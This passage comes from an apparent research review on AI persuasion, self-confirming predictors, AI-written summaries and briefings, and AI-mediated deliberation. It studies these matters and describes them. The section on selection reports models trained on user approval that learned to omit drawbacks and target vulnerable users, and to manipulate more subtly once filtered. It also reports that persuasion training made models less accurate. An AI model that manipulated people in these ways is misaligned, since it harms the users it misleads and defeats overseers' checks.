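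For reflective endorsement, joint scoring would remove a predictor's incentive to steer researchers towards the briefing whose readers are easiest to predict. It would not measure how much a briefing changes what people endorse. Two predictors could tie by correctly forecasting that 63% of people will endorse a policy after reading a model's briefing, and no one would learn that only 52% endorse it after reading one written by a human.

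### Accident and selection

Self-confirmation is accidental if a predictor's output moves people towards its forecast but nothing rewarded the predictor for that. Accidental influence can just as easily push people away from the forecast and make it fail. Self-confirmation is selected if training, or a developer's choice between models, favoured the predictor because its output moved people towards its forecasts. Selection favours only influence that helps forecasts come true, and more training can strengthen that influence.

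Training on a fixed set of past records can't reward a model for its effect on the future. Ordinary retraining doesn't directly reward that effect either, because each round treats the latest outcomes as given. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the score therefore doesn't determine which fixed point is reached. Hudson lists ways influence could still be rewarded. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep the best-performing of several models.

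*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides evidence of accidental self-confirmation in people. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In one experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. They hadn't seen the prediction, so believing that one existed was enough to change some choices.

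In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds. The "AI" made the same prediction every time, always "both boxes" for one group and always "one box" for the other. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% only because people changed their choices, which shows that a predictor's accuracy can rise without it learning anything. The rise came from the "both boxes" group. Their second box was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to switch to taking both. A forecast of endorsement doesn't set people's payoffs in this way, so the 8.5-point rise is a poor guide to how much accuracy such a forecast would gain.

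The evidence for selection comes from simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learning algorithms a task in which guessing badly at one step made a later quantity easier to predict. Ordinary training did not produce learners that exploited this. Population-based training, which runs many learners at once and replaces the worst with copies of the best, often did. In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had designed the simulation so that recommendations changed interests, so some change was expected, but it grew when they switched the training method and kept the same measure of success.

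In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. When users asked whether to try something harmful, the model learned to select what it told them, leaving out the drawbacks much as a slanted briefing would, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the model more highly. In another setting, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while treating the others properly. A check on average behaviour could easily miss that. Using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

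Later work makes selection more plausible but does not show it in a predictor of endorsement. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its output, made a small language model more persuasive. The model trained with one simulated listener, but the gain carried over to other listener models. Its gains were smaller than those of frontier models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. Both papers study rewards for persuasion or approval, whereas a predictor of endorsement would be rewarded for accuracy. So there is evidence from humans for accidental self-confirmation, but the evidence for selection is only that training can make a model more persuasive to simulated users.

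Developers can try to rule out selection. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of a model's published answers never serve as a reward. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and developers don't use the results of deploying it to choose its successors. The safety proof depends on assumptions about training, and the paper describes some components only by the requirements they must meet. The method also doesn't prevent accidental influence, since an honest forecast can still change what people do.

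A developer could break this rule unintentionally by picking the predictor with the best validation score. Suppose two predictors each write a briefing, and 52% of people endorse the policy after reading a human-written control briefing. The first predictor forecasts 52%, but its briefing raises endorsement to 58%. The second forecasts 64%, and 63% of its readers endorse the policy. The developer keeps the second predictor because its error is 1 point and the first's is 6, although the first was exactly right about the people who read the control briefing.

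## Conversations in which AI out-argues human experts

The examples so far assumed that a model's briefing can raise endorsement by 6 to 11 points. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments on how much a model's arguments change people's views. The researchers told language models to argue for one side of a political issue in a text conversation. In a test of reflective endorsement, the model writing the briefing should not be given such an instruction, so these experiments show what a model can do when told to persuade.

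### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between people who talked with a persuader and the control group.

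The researchers went to some lengths to find people who could beat the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
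| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | | Told to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues everyone argued about. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's effect. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI average.

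The effects in the table are points on an agreement scale, whereas the worked examples used the percentage of people who endorse a policy. The share of people who changed sides is closer to that measure. Among people who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. If half of a validation sample began opposed, people who switched to support would make up 24% of the sample after AI conversations and 12% to 17% after human ones. Some would have switched anyway, but that affects both figures. The 7-to-12-point gap makes the 11-point influence effect in the earlier example seem plausible, at least for a model told to persuade.

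In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The stakes were small, but donating meant giving up real money, so the effect went beyond participants telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

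### Slowing the AI down

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. In the first experiment, human debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to about 55 words per message and slowed their replies to about 92 seconds.

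Meanwhile, the debaters had spent two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. It showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI at full speed beat both by about 4 points. (The gap to the coached debaters is a little smaller in the table because its figures pool three experiments.)

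Slowing the models down cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

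This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't establish why. The restriction changed speed and length as well as the number of facts. The paper lists three explanations that its data can't separate. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation is the most worrying for a test of reflective endorsement, because it would mean that people were responding to the list's length. An equally long list for the other side might then have moved them just as far in the opposite direction.

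### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier set of experiments had already pointed to the number of claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, recruited 42,357 British adults, who took part 76,977 times in all between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 707 political stances and 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. On average, a conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points. The researchers measured several possible sources of persuasive power:

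- Using ten times as much computation in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had tuned identically, but not among commercial models, whose developers had tuned them in different ways.
- Further training for persuasion added 2.3 points for the open models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.
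- An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
- Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

A briefing usually gives every reader the same text. Because personalization has only a small effect on persuasion, this may not make a briefing much safer than a chatbot that tailors its arguments to each person.

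A developer's routine update could matter more than any of these. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size and differed mainly in the training OpenAI had added afterwards. So if researchers measure the influence effect of one version of a predictor, their result may be wrong for the next, even if both have the same name.

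The instructions and training methods that increased persuasion mostly also increased the number of factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion across the different instructions. In the later experiments with debaters, the rise from 12 claims to 37 was associated with 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but the lower figure would fit diminishing returns. Claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions in the 2025 experiments, and the remaining 56% could have other causes.

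### Accuracy and persuasion

The models in the 2025 experiments made 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of them accurate, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. This combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for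 the average condition.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims and not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is also avoidable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

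This limits what fact-checking can do for a validation study. Removing false statements from a briefing is worth doing for its own sake, but 70% of the claims made by the most persuasive combination were accurate, and those claims may have accounted for most of the persuasion. Readers also can't be relied on to notice the false claims. In the experiments with debaters, participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

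The 2025 accuracy figures describe models released between 2022 and early 2025, and they shouldn't be taken as error rates for current ones. Later experiments used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that some were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. The finding that AI is more persuasive therefore applies to newer models more reliably than any single accuracy figure does.

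### How long the effects last

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked with debaters, canvassers, ordinary workers or AI. Of these, 2,782 rated their agreement again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up by publishing their analysis plan in advance, but people who had talked with an AI were as likely to respond as those who had talked with a human.

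*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was larger two weeks after the interaction than immediately after it. The study had only about 50 participants, so the apparent growth may be noise.

A validation study that polls people straight after a briefing will therefore measure its influence near its peak. Polling them again months later would be a simple check. If 63% endorse a policy on the day and 53% do so ten months later, the first figure describes a settled view poorly. But fading influence doesn't show that the briefing misled anyone. The effect of talking with a human faded at least as much, and people also forget good reasons. A late poll may measure what people remember rather than what they would think with the facts in front of them.

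### From arguments to briefings

Most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message. It moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, about two-thirds of the effect of talking with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were smaller and could have missed a 3-point gain from interaction. The 200-word result matters for written briefings because it shows that a text shorter than a page can move people by 6 points.

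The information that makes these models persuasive is also what a good briefing should contain. Researchers can't remove the influence by removing the facts, because then people would have nothing to reflect on. They can at least count the claims in each briefing. If the predictor's briefing has 40 claims and the human-written control briefing has 15, a difference in endorsement may come partly from the number of claims, and would then be weak evidence about whether the predictor had slanted them.

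The experiments with debaters also give some reason to think that people could write a briefing as persuasive as an AI's. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the debaters couldn't start typing until the other person had replied, whereas people writing a briefing have weeks. Since the AI and the coached debaters tied when they wrote at the same speed and length, much of the AI's lead may disappear when people have time to assemble their facts.

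The effect of balance is harder to judge from these results because every persuader argued for one side, so any additional claims supported that side. In a briefing with 20 facts for a policy and 20 against, some of the effects should cancel out. None of these experiments measured how much they would cancel, or what happens when a model gives 24 facts for one side and 16 for the other.

The number of facts also has less influence on what people do than on what they say. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, told models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the models to give facts about the issue had one of the largest effects on support for the petition but the smallest effect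 on signing, at 16.2 points. Telling them to combine this strategy with six others raised signing by 23.7 points. Effects on support and on signing were not significantly correlated across conditions, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. The models changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from those who did.

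The usual test of reflective endorsement asks people what they approve of, and facts moved that kind of answer most. Asking them to sign something instead wouldn't solve the problem, since the models were also good at getting people to sign. It would mainly make the test sensitive to other techniques, such as getting people to plan when and how they will act.

Warning people about the source reduces an AI's persuasive effect only a little. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its corrective effect by 28%. A label that only identifies a briefing as AI-written would probably do less. The warning also has a drawback for a validation study, because the model here was correcting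 a mistake and people who discounted it ended up less well informed.

The participants in the two large sets of experiments were paid volunteers from an online panel. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain such conversations in daily life. This doubt is a serious objection to using the results to predict elections, but it matters much less for a validation study, which also pays people to concentrate on a text. The restriction to text matters less for the same reason, although speech or a meeting in person might favour human persuaders. A random sample of the public might still respond differently from people who sign up for online studies.

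The biggest difference from a validation study is that the AI was told to persuade, so effects of 9 to 13 points shouldn't be read as estimates for an ordinary briefing. The 2026 paper on debaters cites earlier research in which chatbots shifted political views without being told to, and in DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues tested models that only discussed policies with people. A predictor whose developer had selected it for forecasts that come true would fall between an AI told to persuade and one giving an ordinary briefing. Nobody would have told it to persuade, but persuasive briefings would have improved its score.

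## AI-written search summaries and briefing papers

A model can also change people's views without arguing for anything. Anyone who summarizes a subject has to decide what to include, stress and put first, and those choices may affect readers' opinions.

### A summary on the search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with mock search pages in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the twelve results, with instructions to cover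 only the benefits or only the harms.

The summaries therefore added no information. The control group had the same facts, and all the groups spent about the same time on the page. People's answers still moved towards the summary they had seen. The table gives the average shift in that direction, compared with the control group, on six-point scales.

| Answer | After a benefits summary | After a harms summary |
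|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Support for policy on it | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Attitudes would shift by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is similar to the 6 or 7 points produced by a 200-word persuasive message in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although people probably hold weaker opinions about sweeteners than about political issues. The two kinds of summary left their readers about 15 points apart, even though both were faithful to the same twelve results.

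Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they covered harms. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes and intentions more among people unfamiliar with the topic, but summaries of harms showed no clear pattern. People who generally trusted AI changed more on several measures. The findings on familiarity and trust are less secure because participants rated both after seeing the page, which could have affected their ratings.

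The finding on familiarity matters for tests of reflective endorsement because researchers give briefings to people who don't yet know the subject. But the experiment measured first impressions. Participants couldn't click on the results, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes. People with more time to think might notice that a summary had left out half the page.

### Order and negative summaries

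Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked more closely at reading order, using shopping instead of public issues. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The summaries came from Amazon's website. The researchers also made an opposite version of each, which covered the same features but reversed the judgments, so a camera described as easy to use was now described as difficult to use.

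Negative summaries had much more influence, especially on people who hadn't yet read the reviews. For a product with an average starting rating, the statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted implies these shifts:

- A negative summary lowered the rating by about 1.5 points if people read it before the reviews, and by 0.6 if they read it afterwards.
- A positive summary raised the rating by about 0.3 points before the reviews and 0.2 afterwards.

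The product description may explain part of the gap between negative and positive summaries, since it presumably gave most people a fairly favourable view and left ratings little room to rise.

Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. This suggests that people can resist a slanted summary if they have already read the material it summarizes, or recover from it if they read that material afterwards. Participants in a validation study usually get the briefing first and may never see the documents behind it. Shoppers may also have trusted the reviews because other customers wrote them, so policy documents may not have the same effect.

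### Asking people whether they were swayed

Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them, so asking readers whether a briefing influenced them may not be a reliable check. Participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been, and the researchers compared these rankings with the changes in participants' ratings. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary had changed a person's rating more than the reviews had, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5% of cases.

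The 28% probably overstates the problem. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and someone can find a source unhelpful while knowing that it changed their mind. The method also attributes the whole change in rating to the first source when both sources agree. Suppose someone lowers a camera's rating from 4 to 2 after reading a negative summary, then reads reviews with the same complaints. The rating stays at 2, so the reviews appear to have had no influence, but the person might have reached 2 from the reviews alone.

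Even with a better measure, asking people whether a briefing influenced them would be a weak check, because they would have to know what they would have thought after reading a different one. Many may also have no change to report. If 40% of readers move one step on a six-point scale and the rest don't move, the average shift is 0.4, about the size that Xu and colleagues found for attitudes. The other 60% could truthfully say that the summary made no difference to their answer. People in that experiment also gave similar usefulness and trust ratings to summaries at the top and in the middle of the page, although the ones at the top shifted attitudes more.

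Labeling text as AI-written doesn't solve this either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with messages on policies such as geoengineering and drug importation. Readers who were told that an AI had written a message found it no less persuasive.

### Accurate summaries can still lean one way

Summaries in ordinary use are less one-sided than those in these experiments. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% could not be verified from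 the article. A manual check suggested that most of the inaccuracies were loose wording or added background, and that fewer than 1% of all sentences were made up.

The summaries were also less partisan than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones had summaries with less slant, while 95% of neutral articles had neutral summaries. More than half of the angry articles had calmer summaries. These results are reassuring for someone choosing between a partisan article and its summary.

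The audit's result is less reassuring for a validation study, partly because of how the audit measured accuracy. It checked whether the article supported each sentence in the summary, so omissions did not lower the score, and the harms-only summary of raw milk would have scored close to 100%.

The measure of slant is also limited because it placed texts on a scale from left to right. A briefing on a street redesign can favour cyclists over shopkeepers without being noticeably left- or right-wing. Even on political questions, a model that tilts 5 points to the left on one policy and 5 to the right on another has no slant on average, but a validation study may ask about only one of them. A language model, GPT-5.2, rated the slant of both articles and summaries, and agreed with human raters 80% of the time on a small sample. If models share an idea of what counts as neutral, a rating by one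 of them could miss a tilt they have in common.

Xia and colleagues found one tilt that all three browsers shared. Articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary 41% of the time, compared with 23% for articles hostile to Republicans. For Democrats the figures were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that journalists may express the two attitudes differently, which would make one easier to lose in a summary. Whatever the reason, people who read only the summaries miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. The audit didn't measure whether this changes anyone's opinion.

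A small slant shared by many sources can matter more than larger slants in random directions. Suppose someone reads 20 articles, each slanted by about 5 points in a random direction. The slants mostly cancel, leaving an average slant of about 1 point. If the same person reads 20 summaries that are each slanted 2 points the same way, nothing cancels and the average is 2 points, even though each summary is fairer than a typical article.

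*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several developers introduced consistent directional biases when they drafted or improved texts on particular contested topics. The paper also examines a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains users' posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. Changing a few lines of instructions could therefore tilt a predictor's briefings on one question, and an audit of the predictor's average slant might not reveal it.

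### Briefings for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, often of 100 to 150 people, who study an issue over several weekends and make recommendations. Experts take a long time to write the briefing papers, which can be hard to read. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) proposes using language models to simplify official texts for such groups. It describes a test in which 92% to 96% of the sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers whether models could improve the information people deliberate on.

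Even when a model only shortens a sentence, it selects which qualification to drop. A human editor can compare the two versions and restore it. Omissions are harder to correct when a model writes the whole briefing, because the editor has to notice that an argument is missing without an earlier version to compare.

In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray tried an early version of ChatGPT as a briefing writer. It produced helpful, balanced overviews of the ethical and legal issues in assisted dying. But it often cited sources that didn't exist, and its answers tended to match the prompt's stance, so an organizer's wording could slant the result. It also left out case studies and personal testimony. Newer models may well do better on all of this, but the missing testimony shows that a briefing can balance two sides and still favour one kind of reason.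 Someone considering assisted dying might give more weight to a dying person's account than to further legal detail.

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, argue for keeping a shared, curated briefing and adding a chatbot that people can question afterwards, because people new to a subject don't know what to ask and a chatbot alone may never bring up something important. They had 200 people vote on a street redesign based on a real project in Lausanne. Half learned about it from text and pictures and half from a narrated 360-degree video with the same facts. Everyone then talked with two chatbots, one for factual questions and one for reflection. Presentation still made a difference. People who had watched the video remembered more, gave more positive feedback and more often mentioned who would benefit.

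AI-written material has already reached voters. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *AI juries assess pros cons of ballot measures* (2026) reports that a man named Shentrup asked the chatbot Claude to simulate citizens' juries on three ballot measures because he couldn't afford real ones. He submitted the results to the official voters' pamphlet for Lane County, Oregon, which printed them. One simulated jury backed a city measure 16 to 7. Shentrup described the exercise as a demonstration, but if someone treated that verdict as a prediction of informed opinion, the election would not be a clean test of it, because voters had the verdict in their pamphlets.

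### Random assignment to AI or human text

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people in a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll to AI-written or human-written briefings on the same question, although a thorough search might find one.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some of them used an AI voter guide built on data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. These voters rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, and they chose candidates who matched their policy preferences better than the comparison group did. But the comparison group used whatever source they preferred, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of having a good guide.

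The closest match is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's summaries or factually accurate ones by GPT-4o about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

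Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries, written without any political instruction, averaged 3.57. When the researchers had GPT-4o frame the events in a liberal way, the average was 3.67, so the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. A conservative framing lowered the average to 3.36. In further checks, GPT-4o also tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way.

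The effect of the default summaries is small, equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100, and not entirely secure. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect in any group. The experiment also covered only two events and one model, and it doesn't establish that Wikipedia's version was neutral. But it is direct evidence that accurate AI text can move opinions away from where a human-written text would leave them, without anyone asking for that.

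An effect this small would be easy to miss in an assembly. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 800 people in each group. Splitting America in One Room's 526 participants between two briefings would put 263 in each group, enough to detect only an effect nearly twice as large. Group discussion would further increase the number of people needed, because people who talk with one another influence each other's answers.

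## An AI mediator that predicts support for statements it wrote

The briefings and summaries described so far gave people something to read before they made up their minds, but Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also drafts the group's conclusion. It writes possible group statements on a political question, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the statements with the highest predicted rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

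### From written opinions to a group statement

The groups usually had five members, who never talked to one another directly. Each dealt privately with the machine, much as divorcing couples sometimes deal with a mediator from separate rooms. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
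3. A second, smaller model, the personalized reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. Members read these winners, rate how much they agree with each and how good its argument is, and rank them. The same voting rule picks one, this time from the real rankings.
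6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which members again rate and rank.
7. Members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

Members also rated their own position on each question before the first round and after the last. Those ratings show whether their views changed, whereas the ratings in steps 5 and 6 only show whether they liked the statements.

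The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings of earlier participants. It gives every statement $s$ a score $r(o,s)$ for a member who wrote opinion $o$, and turns the scores into the probability that this member prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(o,a) - r(o,b))}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. The voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares the candidate statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, and if none does, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful because a language model may draft the same idea several times.

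*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences over statements instead of asking for them. Members rank only the finalists from the simulated election. If the reward model wrongly predicts that a group would dislike a statement, the group never sees it and can't correct the mistake.

The predictions are informative. When the researchers tested the system with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

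### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. In each round, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critique stage. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

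The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

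This experiment can't show whether the machine or the human mediator did more to change people's positions, because everyone read both statements. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much in rounds where the human's statement won as in rounds where the machine's did. So the convergence may come from mediation in general. That would make human mediation a poor baseline for what people would think without a drafted conclusion.

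### How participants' own positions moved

The study measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. If four out of five members agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 points. The gap rose by 6 to 9 points in the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants in total. In the first cohort, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

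On balance, people moved towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. However, the statements didn't neglect the minority. The researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions 96% of the time. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which was more than their share. Perhaps dissenters find it easier to go along with a statement that acknowledges their objections.

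Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%. But in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have found better words for what they already thought, and others may have adopted the machine's version without noticing, but their answers don't show which happened.

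### The virtual citizens' assembly

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies, then selected 200 people to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, the same ones in every group. There were no expert witnesses and no fact-finding phase. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a common shift across groups on five questions:

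| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

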